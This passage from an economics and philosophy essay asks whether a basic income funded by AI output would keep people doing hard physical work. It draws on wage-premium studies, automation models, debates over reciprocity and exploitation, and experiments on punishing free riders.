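| The individual worker as well | 4% higher |
| The worker, the employer and how well they suit each other | 19% higher |

The third estimate is small because people who change jobs often move to an employer that is safer and pays better, which makes it look as though safety raises pay. Comparing jobs within employers removes much of this effect, and Lavetti and Schmutte prefer the last estimate. The pay premium for one extra death per 10,000 workers would be about 1.7%.

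The economist Peter Dorman thinks that most of the pay premiums researchers find for dangerous work don't exist. In *Risk without reward* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, he argues that danger is the only feature of jobs for which researchers claim to have found reliable compensation. Mas shares some of these doubts. Black, Galdo and Liu, who examined the estimates for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 2003, found that small changes in method changed the results greatly and that many estimates were negative. Journals also seem to have favoured results of the expected size. By contrast, Kniesner and Viscusi (2022), in *Compensating Differentials for Occupational Health and Safety Risks*, describe the pay premium for risk as the most enduring measure of how people make decisions about their own safety. A reader commenting on *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears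 its ugly head* (2026), a later post on the same blog, suggested that Dorman objects to the measurements more than to the idea. That seems a fair reading of the whole dispute, but a town still needs the measurements to decide what to pay its crew.

Studies of a change in conditions, or of people's choices between specific offers, are more convincing. After Germany banned smoking indoors, daily earnings in a group of short-hours bar and restaurant jobs fell by 2.5%, according to a study by Wissmann that Mas describes. Pay for these jobs adjusts quickly, so they come close to the market that Smith imagined. The evidence from random safety inspections is less clear. Lee and Taylor found that inspections lowered hourly wages in US factories by 2 to 3%, but a Californian study found no significant change in payrolls. Inspections could also lower pay for a different reason, because an employer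 that has to spend money on safety may have less left for wages.

Mas and Pallais asked how much pay people would give up for better working arrangements. On average, workers would take 8% less to work from home. Yet in ordinary wage data, jobs done from home pay about 10% more, which would imply that people dislike working from home. Simple wage comparisons can mislead, which suggests that the low pay of hard jobs is poor evidence that people don't mind doing them.

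Mas and Pallais also found that people who would pay a lot to avoid irregular schedules were just as likely to have them as anyone else. In the example above, by contrast, the people who minded a job least were the ones who did it. A dividend might improve the match between workers and jobs by letting people who hate a job leave. Workers' tastes seem to differ enough for this to matter. Lamadon, Lise and colleagues (2025) find that workers agree about which firms pay the most but disagree about which they would rather work for, and that the non-pay side of jobs accounts for half of the variation in wages an individual worker faces.

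There is also some evidence that people demand more pay for unpleasant work as they grow richer. Night work in the United States fell sharply between the early 1970s and the early 1990s, and Hamermesh, whose study Mas cites, attributes this to rising incomes. The Environmental Protection Agency makes a similar assumption when it decides how much a reduction in deaths is worth. It takes estimates from studies published between 1974 and 1991, mostly based on pay for dangerous jobs, and raises them for growth in real incomes since then. Both examples support the direction of the formula, but they don't establish that the pay people demand for hard work rises exactly in proportion to income, and a dividend of $60,000 is far outside the range of these studies.

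### Would people gain the power to refuse bad jobs?

Supporters of basic income often argue that it would force employers to improve bad jobs, because people could afford to turn them down. The closest thing to a large test came in the United States after 2020, when low-paid workers suddenly had more choice. Autor, Dube and McGrew (2023) found in *The Unexpected Compression* that pay at the 10th percentile, the level that a tenth of workers fall below, rose by 7.8% after inflation between January 2020 and June 2023. High earners did much worse, and the gap between the two narrowed, undoing about a third of its growth over the previous four decades.

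The gap narrowed slightly more in states that had no minimum wage above the federal one, so minimum wages were not the main cause. It narrowed most where worker shortages were greatest. The gains went to people who changed employers, especially young workers without a college education, and low-paid workers became quicker to leave employers that paid less. Autor and colleagues conclude that employers lost some of their power to hold wages down.

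They offer three possible reasons for this loss of power: government payments during the pandemic left households with more savings, mass layoffs broke workers' ties to their old employers, and workers learned that better-paid jobs existed. Their comparison of states measures the effect of labour shortages but does not separate out the effect of cash. So the episode is good evidence that pay in bad jobs rises when people can leave, but only weak evidence that savings are what let them leave.

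A worker who quits a bad job needs somewhere better to go. In OpenResearch's trial, $1,000 a month did not lead people to better jobs, although there were too few recipients to put pressure on any employer. *The Chart that Explains Work in America* (Garcia and Glasner, 2026) concludes from US wages since 1982 that sustained labour shortages matter a great deal for widespread pay growth. A dividend might create a shortage of cleaners by letting some of them stop working. But if AI were removing office jobs at the same time, many former clerks might apply for the vacant cleaning jobs.

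In the United States, wage growth in August 2026 was 5.0% for people who had changed jobs and 3.6% for those who had not, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Wage Growth Tracker* (2026). CBS News' *How lower-paid workers are getting their biggest pay raise in years* (2026) reports that some workers are gaining by moving while others are "job-hugging", or staying put, because of AI. But after inflation, the hourly pay of production and other non-managerial workers is lower than it was in February, by 1.4% on one measure, according to Chinn's *Inflation Adjusted Average Hourly Earnings below February 2026 Levels* (2026).

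A person's power to refuse work would also depend on the size of the dividend and on their obligations. A single adult with a $60,000 dividend and no debts could turn down night shifts in a sewer for years. A parent supporting two children and a sick partner on one $12,000 dividend could do so for a few weeks, perhaps long enough to find a day job. Those weeks would still help, and could help someone with an abusive manager a lot, but they would not do much to raise the pay of sewer work.

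### What dearer work does to the dividend

The people who receive the dividend would pay much of the cost of higher wages. If the crew's pay doubles, water bills go up. People who need a lot of care would lose the most. Suppose a disabled man with a $60,000 dividend pays for 20 hours of help a week at $20 an hour, or $20,800 a year. That leaves him $39,200. If carers' pay doubles, he has only $18,400 left, while a neighbour who needs no care is barely affected.

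Raising the dividend to make up for higher prices would push prices up further. Suppose care, repairs and similar work make up 30% of what people buy, and a $60,000 dividend doubles the price of this work. What people used to buy for $60,000 now costs $78,000. If the government raises the dividend to $78,000, the formula above implies that wages for hard jobs must rise by another 30%, so prices rise again. Prices stop rising only when the dividend reaches $105,000, which buys what $60,000 bought at the start. If this work made up half of what people bought, no dividend would be large enough to make up for the higher prices.

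This example is pessimistic because it assumes that people buy the same things at any price, that the price of the work rises in step with wages, and that nobody finds a way to do the work with fewer people. In practice, people would wash their own windows and families would do more of the caring themselves. But a government that promised a dividend worth $60,000 at today's prices would be promising more than it seemed to.

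Employers can also make the job better, which is the other half of Rosen's theory. Suppose ten people do a job that is worse than the alternative by 0.2, so each needs the $8,900 premium calculated earlier. Their employer could remove the unpleasantness with ventilation, lifting equipment and more staff at night, for $150,000 a year. Without a dividend, the premiums cost about $89,000, so the employer pays them and leaves the job as it is. With a $60,000 dividend, they cost about $221,000, so the employer fixes the job instead.

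### Why dearer work makes robots more attractive

Higher wages also increase the incentive to replace workers with machines. In the earlier pipe-repair example, a robot costs $60,000 a year and saves 24 worker-hours per repair. If 40% of adults are needed for hard work and the dividend is $60,000, the pay of $73,500 comes to about $37 an hour over a 2,000-hour year, and the robot saves money where mains burst more than 68 times a year. Doubling the dividend to $120,000 lowers that threshold to 34 bursts. If only 10% of adults are needed and the dividend is $60,000, pay is under $7 an hour and the robot saves money only above about 376 bursts a year. A large dividend would therefore create the strongest incentive to automate in a society that still needed many people to do hard work.

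Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, reach a different conclusion, that a basic income leaves the incentive to automate unchanged. In their model, several firms sell to the same customers, who include their own workers. Each task costs a wage w if a person does it and c if AI does it, so automating one task saves s = w − c. The worker who loses the job then spends less. The lost spending per task is ℓ = λ(1 − η)w, where λ is the share of income that workers spend on these firms' products and η is the share of lost pay that they replace, for example with a new job. But a firm that automates bears only its own share of the loss, 1/N of it if there are N firms. Automation also gets harder as a firm does more of it, at a rate k. Each firm therefore does best by automating a share of tasks equal to

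α = (s − ℓ/N)/k.

The firms would do better as a group if each automated only the smaller share (s − ℓ)/k, which takes the whole loss of spending into account. Each firm automates more than that, even though it can see that everyone will lose, and only a tax on automation closes the gap completely.

A basic income in this model adds the same amount to customers' spending however much the firms automate. It raises the firms' profits but doesn't appear in the formula for α. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that it could have an indirect effect, because higher profits may attract more firms and the gap grows with the number of firms. They also warn against judging every kind of basic income by this result.

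The paper's conclusion depends on the wage, which is fixed in the main model. In an extension, wages fall as automation puts people out of work, but a basic income never raises them. If people who receive a dividend refuse to work for the old wage, the wage rises, and so does the saving from automating their jobs.

The paper's example values show how much this could matter. With a wage of 1, c = 0.3, λ = 0.5, η = 0.3, seven firms and k = 1, each firm automates 65% of its tasks. If a dividend raised the wage by 20%, which the paper does not assume, the saving would rise from 0.7 to 0.9 and the lost spending from 0.35 to 0.42, so each firm would automate 84%. The share that is best for all the firms together would also rise, from 35% to 48%, so some of the extra automation would be good for the group. But the gap between the two shares would still widen, from 30 to 36 percentage points.

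The right assumption depends on the job and the size of the dividend. A fixed wage is reasonable for a call centre when AI has just put thousands of call-centre workers out of a job, because plenty of people will apply at the old pay, particularly if the dividend is small. It is much less reasonable for sewer work when everyone gets a dividend of $60,000 a year. The model also assumes that, apart from the difficulty of fitting AI into the firm, AI can already do each task for no more than a worker's wage. That is not yet true of repairing an old main. Higher pay could persuade investors to fund research on a robot for that job, but the research might not succeed.

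Investment in automation would not necessarily go to the worst jobs. Investors care about the total wages a machine could save. An unpleasant job done by a million people, such as cleaning offices, may attract far more investment than a dreadful one done by a few thousand, such as clearing sewers, even if sewer workers' pay has risen much faster.

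## Is it fair for some to live on the dividend while others do the work?

Even if higher pay keeps the repair crew going, a plumber on the crew may still resent her neighbour. He is as fit as she is and gets the same $12,000 dividend, but he spends his days fishing and she goes out at two in the morning to keep his tap running. Philosophers have argued about cases like this for decades, usually with a surfer as the example. The anthology *Basic Income* (Widerquist, Noguera and colleagues, 2013) reprints many of the main contributions.

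### The reciprocity objection

The political theorist Jon Elster wrote in 1986 that "it is unfair for able-bodied people to live off the labor of ..." *Who Exploits Who* (Widerquist, 2006) quotes this line as an example of the reciprocity objection, which holds that people who can contribute but don't treat contributors unfairly when they take a share of the social product.

The American philosopher John Rawls reached a similar view by counting free time as a good, like income. His theory of justice gives priority to the people with the least, so he had to decide whether they include someone with no income who surfs all day off Malibu, and he thought they did not. The surfer has eight more hours of leisure a day than a full-time worker, and society can count those hours as equal to everything the worst-off worker has. If that worker lives on $25,000 a year, the surfer already has the equivalent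 and has no claim to public money. But Rawls added that society must then make sure worthwhile work is generally available. A clerk who lost his job to software and can't find another did not choose his free time, so this argument does not apply to him.

Stuart White, a British political theorist, set out the objection step by step in a 1997 article and returned to the subject in his book *The Civic Minimum* (2003). In plain words, his argument is:

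1. People produce most of what an income buys by working together.
2. Anyone who willingly enjoys those benefits owes a productive contribution in return, if they are able to make one.
3. An able person who lives on a basic income and does nothing useful enjoys the benefits without contributing.
4. That person takes unfair advantage of the people who do contribute.
5. A basic income large enough to live on makes this possible, so it is unjust.

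White argues that a person's contribution does not have to match what they receive, because requiring a match would leave people born with less marketable talents with less. He asks everyone to do a reasonable number of hours of socially useful work, with fewer hours for people whose disabilities make work harder. Someone who can't work at all owes nothing, and someone who spends those hours nursing his mother has arguably done his share, even though nobody pays him.

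### Why Van Parijs would feed the surfers

The best-known reply is that the money does not come from other people's work. The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs argued this in *Why Surfers Should Be Fed* (1991). He believes a just society gives as much real freedom as possible to the people who have the least of it. He defines real freedom as having the means to pursue whatever life you want, including one spent surfing.

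Van Parijs imagines two equally talented people. Crazy wants a high income and works hard for it, while Lazy prefers free time. The highest basic income that taxes could sustain would delight Lazy and make Crazy miserable. Van Parijs doesn't think her misery alone makes this unfair, because he holds people responsible for their own tastes. But he wants a basic income that favours neither way of life.

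To find it, he gives each of them an equal plot of land and lets them trade. Crazy wants more land than her share, and Lazy will happily give up his plot for part of what she grows on it. The basic income is each person's share of the value of all the land, and the people who use the land pay for it. For example, if each plot rents for $5,000 a year and Crazy uses both, she owes $10,000 but receives the $5,000 basic income, so she pays $5,000 overall. Lazy uses no land and receives $5,000. If he farmed his own plot instead, he would owe $5,000 and receive $5,000.

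Van Parijs applies the same rule to everything people inherit or receive as gifts, which he put at 10 to 15% of national income. In the imaginary town, which produces $60,000 a year for each adult, that would be $6,000 to $9,000 per adult. The real figure would be lower, because people who expect a heavy tax on what they leave behind will save less.

Since this is too little to live on, Van Parijs adds jobs to the assets to be shared. Employers often pay more than they need to fill a post. This is because replacing staff costs money, which gives existing workers bargaining power, and because people may work harder if they have a good job to lose. A good job is therefore a scarce asset, like land, and some people have one while others who are just as able do not. An employment rent is the difference between what people get from their job and the lower pay that would still fill it. Van Parijs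 would share these rents among everyone.

In a hypothetical town with 100 equally able adults, 60 jobs pay $50,000 each. If employers could fill all 60 at $35,000, the other $15,000 of each salary would be rent, for a total of $900,000, or $9,000 per adult. If they had to pay $50,000 to fill the jobs, there would be no rent to share. Nobody can hold an auction for every job to find its rent, so Van Parijs settles for taxing pay.

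On this view, the surfers live on their own share of land, inheritances and job rents, while people with attractive jobs take more than their share. Van Parijs says he is one of those who take more.

Awkwardly, his argument supports taxing the remaining physical jobs only when more people want them than can get them. If AI removes most office jobs and hundreds of former clerks apply for every place on the repair crew, a crew job may carry a large rent, and taxing it to pay the unsuccessful applicants seems fair. But if the town struggles to find a crew, nobody is missing out, and a plumber whose extra pay only just makes up for the cold and the mud has no rent to share. A tax on all wages would still take some of her extra pay, though she could leave if the job was no longer worth it.

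### Does Lazy exploit Crazy?

According to BIEN, an international basic income network, David Piachaud of the London School of Economics objects that Van Parijs ignores the difference between people who can't find work and people who don't want it. Van Parijs partly allows for this, because the job rents disappear if all unemployment is voluntary. But when there are rents to share, his scheme pays people who never wanted a job the same as people who looked for one and couldn't find it.

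The Dutch philosopher Gijs van Donselaar argues in *The Right to Exploit* (2009) that people who live on such a dividend can be exploiting those who work. By his definition, A exploits B if A is better off and B worse off than either would have been without the other. Suppose there are four plots of land. Without the other, Lazy would farm one and Crazy would farm three. Van Parijs would give them two each and let them trade, so Lazy would farm one plot and rent the other to Crazy. Crazy would then farm the same three plots as he would have without Lazy, but he would no longer keep the whole crop. Van Donselaar considers it parasitic for Lazy to collect rent on land he never wanted to use.

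If Crazy wants only two plots, she has no reason to rent any of Lazy's land. Van Parijs's reasoning then justifies a basic income of zero, although a government could still tax Crazy and pay Lazy something. So the highest basic income that taxes can sustain may be much larger than the one a person has a right to.

Widerquist replies that most of these conclusions depend on examples with two people and very specific assumptions about what they want. He argues that under other reasonable assumptions, unconditional payments exploit nobody and work requirements can be exploitative. He also thinks reciprocity supports a basic income, because people who claim land force everyone else to stay off it and, in his view, owe them an unconditional income as compensation.

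White himself accepts that everyone has a right to a share of natural resources, because nobody produced them. But he would share the value of jobs and most other wealth only with people willing to contribute, because jobs exist only when people work together and most other wealth comes from work. Brian Barry, another contributor to the anthology, thinks the exploitation objection is a good reason not to pay the highest basic income possible. He would still support one that covers subsistence, because he thinks its benefits outweigh the unfairness.

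### Could the plumber and her neighbour swap places?

Suppose the plumber earns $40,000 a year and receives the $12,000 dividend, for a total of $52,000, but has to work on some very cold nights. Her neighbour lives on the dividend alone and spends his time by the river. If he could join the crew tomorrow and she could quit, both have the life they prefer, and it is hard to say what she has lost.

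She could still object to how the town raises the money. With the 21% tax on owners' income described earlier, she pays nothing towards his fishing. With a 50% tax on wages, she pays $20,000, gets back $12,000 and ends up with $32,000. If she keeps working, that shows she prefers $32,000 with the job to $12,000 without it, but not that the tax is fair.

She might also think that the town would collapse if everyone lived like him. The political philosopher Robert van der Veen expects much of the resentment of non-workers to rest on this thought, and answers that a sustainable basic income would not be attractive enough for everyone to choose to live on it. But a sustainable scheme may still work only because some people choose to do necessary tasks that others avoid, and that they dislike as much as most people do. Birnbaum (2011), in *Should surfers be ostracized?*, calls this the structural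 exploitation objection.

So it matters why the plumber chose the crew. If she likes the work, or minds it less than he would, she has little to complain about. But if they dislike it equally, and she does it because she has two children while he has savings, they can't really swap places, because only he can afford to turn the work down.

Next, suppose only the plumber has the skill. Her neighbour can't take her job, even if he would like the pay, so he may be the one with a complaint. She may also have a duty that he doesn't. Berkey (2026), in *Productive Justice*, describes the philosopher G. A. Cohen's case of a woman who could be a doctor or a gardener. If both jobs paid the same, she would choose gardening. She will work as a doctor only for more than double the normal salary, although even on the normal salary she would enjoy her life as a doctor more than most people enjoy theirs.

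Cohen thinks someone who could be a doctor acts wrongly if she refuses to do the job on the normal salary, but that the state may not force her. Her duty to take the job applies only if the work would leave her no worse off overall than other people. A plumber who spends her nights in freezing trenches on normal pay might well be worse off than most, and then it would not be wrong for her to ask for more. If she enjoyed the work and held out for triple pay because nobody else could do it, Cohen would object.

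Finally, suppose only one of them is healthy. If it is the plumber, the reciprocity objection disappears, because her neighbour can't contribute and so owes nothing. He might gladly trade his free time for her health. But if the plumber has a ruined back and keeps digging because the dividend doesn't cover her family's rent, while her fit neighbour fishes, her complaint is very strong. Part of her complaint is about the size of the dividend, since a larger one would let her stop.

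A town that wanted to pay only people who are sick or willing to work would have to test everyone's health and effort, and it would make mistakes. This is one reason to pay the angler even if he doesn't deserve it. Van Donselaar's article *In Company of the Funny Sunny Surfer off Malibu* lists three kinds of defence for the surfer. He might deserve compensation because others use his share of resources or spoil nature. He might deserve a reward for some contribution, such as obeying the law. Or society might tolerate paying him even though he doesn't deserve it, because the policy does good in other ways.

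### Who makes what the dividend buys?

The plumber and her neighbour are each free to stop working, but if everyone who could fix the pipes stopped, the tap would run dry. Alex Gourevitch, a political theorist at Brown University, argues that many left-wing supporters of basic income overlook this. Money is worth something only if there are goods to buy with it, and someone has to produce them. He imagines a society of a billion people that produces enough food, housing, clothing and medical care for 800 million. Prices rise until the basic income no longer covers everyone's needs, and some people have to work. So a basic income can be unconditional for each person only because enough other people work.

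Gourevitch calls the work that produces these goods necessary labour, and he sees three ways to get people to do it.

- **Force.** Today people take jobs mostly because they need the money to live. A government could also order them to work. A basic income removes the need for money, and its supporters oppose compulsory service.
- **Culture.** People may work because they think they should, or because others would look down on them if they didn't. But the writers Gourevitch criticises want to get rid of the work ethic as well, because they think it ties people to bad jobs.
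- **Incentives.** A society can pay extra for the work it needs.

Supporters of a basic income who reject both force and cultural pressure to work are left with incentives, and Gourevitch argues that these would not be enough. Someone would have to decide which work is necessary, so that the extra pay went to nurses and pipefitters rather than to any job, and he says no supporter has worked out how. If nobody felt a duty to help, pay would have to be extremely high. The work would fall to whoever wanted the money most, which he considers arbitrary, and the supply of labour would depend on people's changing tastes. He expects such a society to bring back some kind of force, start a campaign to praise work, or give up its basic income.

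Gourevitch's starting point is hard to dispute, but his case against incentives is weaker. When a water main bursts, people will pay to fix it without a committee deciding that the repair is necessary. A dividend would help poorer people bid for the work they need, although richer people could still outbid them. In the earlier example of hard jobs, the pay needed to fill them depended mostly on how many adults they required. So Gourevitch may be right about a society that needs half its adults to dig trenches and staff care homes, but wrong about one that needs only a few crews.

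A society could also pay a dividend and keep its work ethic. Gourevitch mainly criticizes people who want to abolish both the need and the duty to work. But Birnbaum sees a difficulty with keeping the work ethic too. If people feel strongly obliged to work, they lose much of the freedom that the basic income was supposed to give them. If they feel only mildly encouraged, the scheme still depends on a few people doing the unpleasant jobs.

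The sociologist David Calnitsky is one of the supporters Gourevitch has in mind. He values basic income because it would let people refuse abusive employers, unpleasant work and domination at home. His published debate with Gourevitch is mainly about politics. Gourevitch and Stanczyk's *The Basic Income Illusion* (2018) argued that a generous basic income can't replace labour organising, because only an already powerful movement could win one. Calnitsky's *Does Basic Income Assume a Can Opener?* (2018) welcomed the criticism but disagreed with central parts of it. Its title refers to a joke about an economist stranded with a can of beans who proposes to assume a can opener. Gourevitch and Stanczyk similarly accuse basic income supporters of assuming the movement they need.

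Calnitsky's best answer to who will work is to set basic income at what he calls a "Goldilocks" level. Overland's *The radical potential of a universal basic income* (2018) explains that if pay is substantially higher than the basic income, many people will still choose to work for the extra money. That fits the trial of $1,000 a month, in which most recipients kept working. But a level that keeps enough people in work overall could still leave the town short of people willing to clear its sewers. A dividend small enough to fill those jobs might also be too small to let anyone refuse them, and Calnitsky wanted a basic income so that people could refuse.

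### May a society make people do the work?

Lucas Stanczyk, Gourevitch's co-author, asks what justice requires when pay does not attract enough people. Berkey explains his argument through three claims that many people accept:

- People do nothing unjust by choosing any legal job they like.
- The state may not force people into particular jobs, except to protect basic liberties, as with military conscription in wartime.
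- Justice requires a society to provide more than liberty, including things like basic medical care.

Stanczyk argues that these claims cannot all be true. If no doctor wants to work in a poor region, no doctor has a duty to go there, and the state may not send one, then nobody has done the residents an injustice by leaving them without care. Yet the third claim implies that they have suffered one. The same reasoning applies to a district where nobody will repair the water supply.

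Against the obvious solution of offering more money, Stanczyk argues that poor countries can't match what doctors earn in rich ones, that rich countries may have more urgent uses for the money, and that very high pay widens the gap between doctors and the people they treat. Berkey adds that perhaps no sum would attract enough people.

Stanczyk gives up the second claim. He thinks a state may require people to work as doctors or nurses if it shares the burden fairly. It could make medical graduates serve in neglected areas for a time in return for free training, or stop them from moving abroad for a few years. He doesn't think this takes away anyone's freedom to choose a job, since people who don't want to serve can choose another profession.

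Berkey points out that this freedom could defeat the policy. In his example, a country trains the 1,000 doctors a year it needs, but too few of them go to the poor regions. The government introduces two years of compulsory service. Some students then choose other careers, the country trains only 800 doctors, and it still can't provide basic care for everyone.

The problem could be worse for a repair crew. Few students give up a medical career lightly, but a young person with a dividend could easily decide against a plumbing apprenticeship with two years of night shifts. The town could avoid this by requiring service from every adult, but then nobody could escape by choosing another trade, and Stanczyk could no longer say that the policy leaves people free to choose. Cohen thinks that people have a duty to do needed work but that nobody may force them, so his view relies on their goodwill.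 The philosopher Paula Casal thinks that even this moral pressure is incompatible with a free choice of occupation. Cécile Fabre thinks that Cohen's commitment to equality should lead him to accept compulsion.

### Does it matter that machines earn the money?

The classic version of the objection assumes that workers pay for the idle. If machines earn most of the income, many people would say that the angler lives off machines and takes nothing from the plumber. More than 1,000 people have signed the AI Pledge for Humanity, including former presidential candidate Andrew Yang, Nobel Prize-winning economist Vernon Smith and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. They argue that AI learned from what people wrote, drew and recorded, and depends on publicly funded research. They call an unconditional income paid for by AI a "rightful inheritance" that would turn "nonhuman labor into human freedom".

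White's theory gives some support to living on the dividend without working. He imagines five people who work together on an island for ten years, build machines and then all die at once. Five new people arrive and find the machines. White thinks the newcomers should share them equally, like natural resources, because nobody alive made them. On this view, someone who takes a share and does no work is not taking advantage of the others.

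But AI isn't much like those machines, because many of the people who made it are alive. Engineers design the chips, electricians wire the data centres, and living writers produced much of the training text. White's reasoning would cover the mathematics, the language and the older books, but not a data centre built last year. He also doubted that wealth left by earlier generations could fund a substantial basic income, although he was writing about the 1990s economy. If AI made old knowledge very profitable, the share that nobody alive had earned might be much larger, though it would still be very hard to measure.

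The signatories also argue that everyone has already contributed to AI. This defence is different because it starts from the premise that people must contribute. It works for someone who has spent twenty years answering questions on a plumbing forum, but not for a child born next year or a man who has never written anything online. They would have to rely on the inheritance argument.

Nieswandt (2020), in *Automation, Basic Income and Merit*, explains why it matters whether a dividend is an inheritance or a form of help. People can live on wages, income from capital or government payments. She argues that both of the last two groups live off other people's work, but the public treats them very differently. Most people think shareholders have earned their income but see welfare as a gift that only people with no alternative should accept. On this view, a basic income paid because software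 has left people unable to earn a living is still a gift, and the robots' owners still have the right to everything the robots produce.

Nieswandt's point about owners doesn't depend on her doubt that AI would leave many people without work. The plumber may resent the angler for living on $12,000 a year without working, but another neighbour may live on $200,000 from shares in a robot company and fish just as often. Someone who inherited those shares has contributed no more than the angler. An owner who saved for decades to buy them can say the money paid for machines, so the comparison works best for inherited wealth. In the same anthology, Andrew Levine notes that rich people already have a right to be idle, and sees a case for extending it to everyone.

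Van Donselaar's test gives a similar result. The angler would never have built or run a data centre, so by that standard he has no more claim to income from one than Lazy has to rent on land he wouldn't farm. But most shareholders would have no claim either, since they wouldn't have built or run one themselves.

### Machines can pay for care but not provide the hours

The inheritance argument can justify the dividend, but it leaves open who will do the work that the money buys. The town pays $15 million a year in wages. If all of it goes to physical work at $40 an hour, it buys 375,000 hours of care, cleaning and repairs a year. Taxing machine owners instead of workers doesn't reduce those hours.

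| Adults who do the work | Hours each per year | Hours each per year if the town needs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 | 75 | 750 |
| 2,500 | 150 | 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 375 | 3,750 |

The average adult's share of 75 hours a year is less than two weeks of full-time work. If the town needs only this much, about 190 full-time workers could do all of it, and the angler's idleness adds very little work for each of the others. If it needs ten times as much and only 1,000 adults are willing, each must work 72 hours a week, all year. The strength of the reciprocity objection therefore depends on how much work machines leave undone, which can't be worked out from a theory of inheritance.

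The angler uses 75 hours of other people's work a year, if everyone uses the same amount, and supplies none, but he pays for it. If the dividend is rightfully his, he is doing what anyone does who hires a plumber, and she can spend the money on things that machines make. She has no complaint against him as long as the pay is good and she is free to refuse the job. This is the strongest argument for the dividend, but it doesn't give him a right to the plumber's time. If she and everyone else who can do the job refuse, he can't get his pipes fixed.

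Celentano (2023), in *Labor automation for fair cooperation*, calls this the "somebody's got to do it" problem and says that reallocating income cannot solve it. She thinks everyone should benefit from automation in their work as well as in their income. In *Automation, Labour Justice, and Equality* (2019), she criticised basic income supporters for assuming that sharing income would by itself lead to fair work.

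Celentano judges a job by whether it gives people security, some control over what they do, a chance to develop their abilities, and dignity and recognition. Employers and investors should weigh these as well as cost when they choose what to automate. On the repair crew, the cheapest option might be software that plans every job and gives orders through an earpiece, while the plumber only digs. Celentano's test would favour a machine that did the digging and left the plumber to work out what was wrong. If bad tasks remain, she would divide them among the workers so that each has as few as possible.

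The drawback of sharing out this work is that a person who clears sewers every day is faster and probably safer than twenty people who each do it once a month. Sharing it out also wouldn't answer the plumber's complaint about her neighbour the angler, because Celentano divides the bad tasks among workers and the angler doesn't work.

In *Productive Justice in the 'Post-Work Future'*, Althorpe and Finneron-Burns consider a future in which machines do most paid and unpaid work. They argue that people could get most of the benefits of work in other ways, with money from a basic income and skills, company and meaning from their free time. But they expect care to be harder to automate than other work because it depends on feelings between people, and they conclude that everyone should share its burdens equally.

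They also count unpaid care as work, which changes who looks idle. If the angler spends his evenings washing and feeding his father, he may already do more than his share, and the plumber may do less. If he does no care work, then by their argument he has a duty to help, wherever his dividend comes from. But a frail man might not want a carer who is there only out of duty, and equal sharing would have to allow for people who are bad at the work as well as people who dislike it.

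## Do people accept payments to those who could work but do not?

The angler may have a right to his dividend, but he will keep receiving it only while enough voters support it. Their sense of fairness may not match any philosopher's theory. Researchers have measured it in laboratories and surveys, and Switzerland held a referendum on a basic income in 2016.

### Paying to punish people who don't contribute

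In experiments, people often cooperate with others who cooperate and pay to punish those who don't, even when they can't expect to gain from it. Economists call this strong reciprocity. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) tested it on 112 students in groups of four.

In each round, every student received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four group members, so it earned 1.6 tokens for the group but only 0.4 for the person who gave it. If all four gave everything, each would finish the round with 32 tokens. If one student kept everything while the other three gave everything, that student would finish with 44 and the others with 24.

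In half of the rounds, students then saw what each member had given and could spend tokens to punish one another. Each punishment point cut the target's earnings for that round by 10%. One point cost the punisher one token, and ten points cost 30.

| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| New groups every round, all ten rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
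| New groups every round, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout, all ten rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group throughout, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Students punished others even when the groups changed every round and they were very unlikely to benefit from anyone's better behaviour later. In the groups that stayed together, those who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received an average of 6.8 punishment points and lost about 68% of their earnings. At that rate, the student with 44 tokens would keep about 14.

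Punishment doesn't always leave a group better off. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, ran 360 versions of the game with 7,100 participants. In the first set of games, punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of what people had. But punishing cost tokens, and average group earnings fell from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 means nobody contributes and 1 means everybody contributes everything. The effect on earnings ranged from a 44% loss to a 43% gain, depending on the setting.

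The game most resembles a dividend funded by taxes on wages, because the free rider takes a share of what the others put in. If the money comes from taxing the owners of machines, the experiment is a weaker guide to how the plumber will react.

### Who people think deserves help

Fong, Bowles and Gintis (2004), in *Strong Reciprocity and the Welfare State*, argue that the same instinct shapes support for welfare. They combined five questions from a 1998 Gallup survey of about 5,000 Americans into a scale of support for redistribution. People who thought bad luck alone caused poverty scored 0.50 standard deviations higher than people who blamed lack of effort alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the first group was more supportive than roughly 69% of the second. The gap was about as large as the one between people with annual household incomes under $10,000 and those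 with incomes over $150,000.

Beliefs about luck and effort predicted views on redistribution even among Americans who earned less than $30,000 and didn't expect to be better off in five years, so the link can't be only rich people calling the poor lazy to justify keeping their money. Dislike of taxes doesn't explain it either, since people who stressed effort were more willing to spend on the military.

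An experiment by Fong gives stronger evidence. Donors read a survey that a real welfare recipient had filled in, then decided how much of a sum of money to give her. Fong matched donors and recipients at random, and donors gave significantly more to recipients who said they wanted to work. Donors gave only once, so they had no reason to worry about discouraging anyone from working. But the experiment varied what recipients said they wanted, not whether they had to work in return, so it is only indirect evidence about work requirements.

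Fong and colleagues cite a finding that 60% of Americans think the poor are lazy, compared with 27% of Europeans. But Europeans who think so are also less generous. In a 1989 survey of 12 countries, people who blamed poverty on laziness were 0.42 standard deviations less concerned about poverty than everyone else. That gap was more than four times as large as the gap in concern between the richest and poorest quarters of families.

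The Dutch sociologist Wim van Oorschot has identified five criteria Europeans use to decide which groups to help first: how much control people have over their situation, whether they seem grateful, whether they have contributed or will, whether they seem to belong, and how much they need. The European Social Survey's *Europeans receptive to new welfare policy ideas* reports results from 23 countries that fit these criteria. People favoured support for the elderly, while a considerable share opposed support for the unemployed and immigrants. Nobody chooses to grow old, and most pensioners have already worked. A fit, childless person who fishes instead of working would do badly on control and contribution, while a neighbour who ruined her back digging trenches would do well on both.

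Bowles and Gintis wrote in Boston Review that people's notions of fairness "stop far short of unconditional altruism" towards the poor. In *Bowles and Gintis Reply*, they added that ideas of what counts as a contribution can change, but they did not think reciprocity could extend to Van Parijs's unconditional income.

### How voters respond to a basic income

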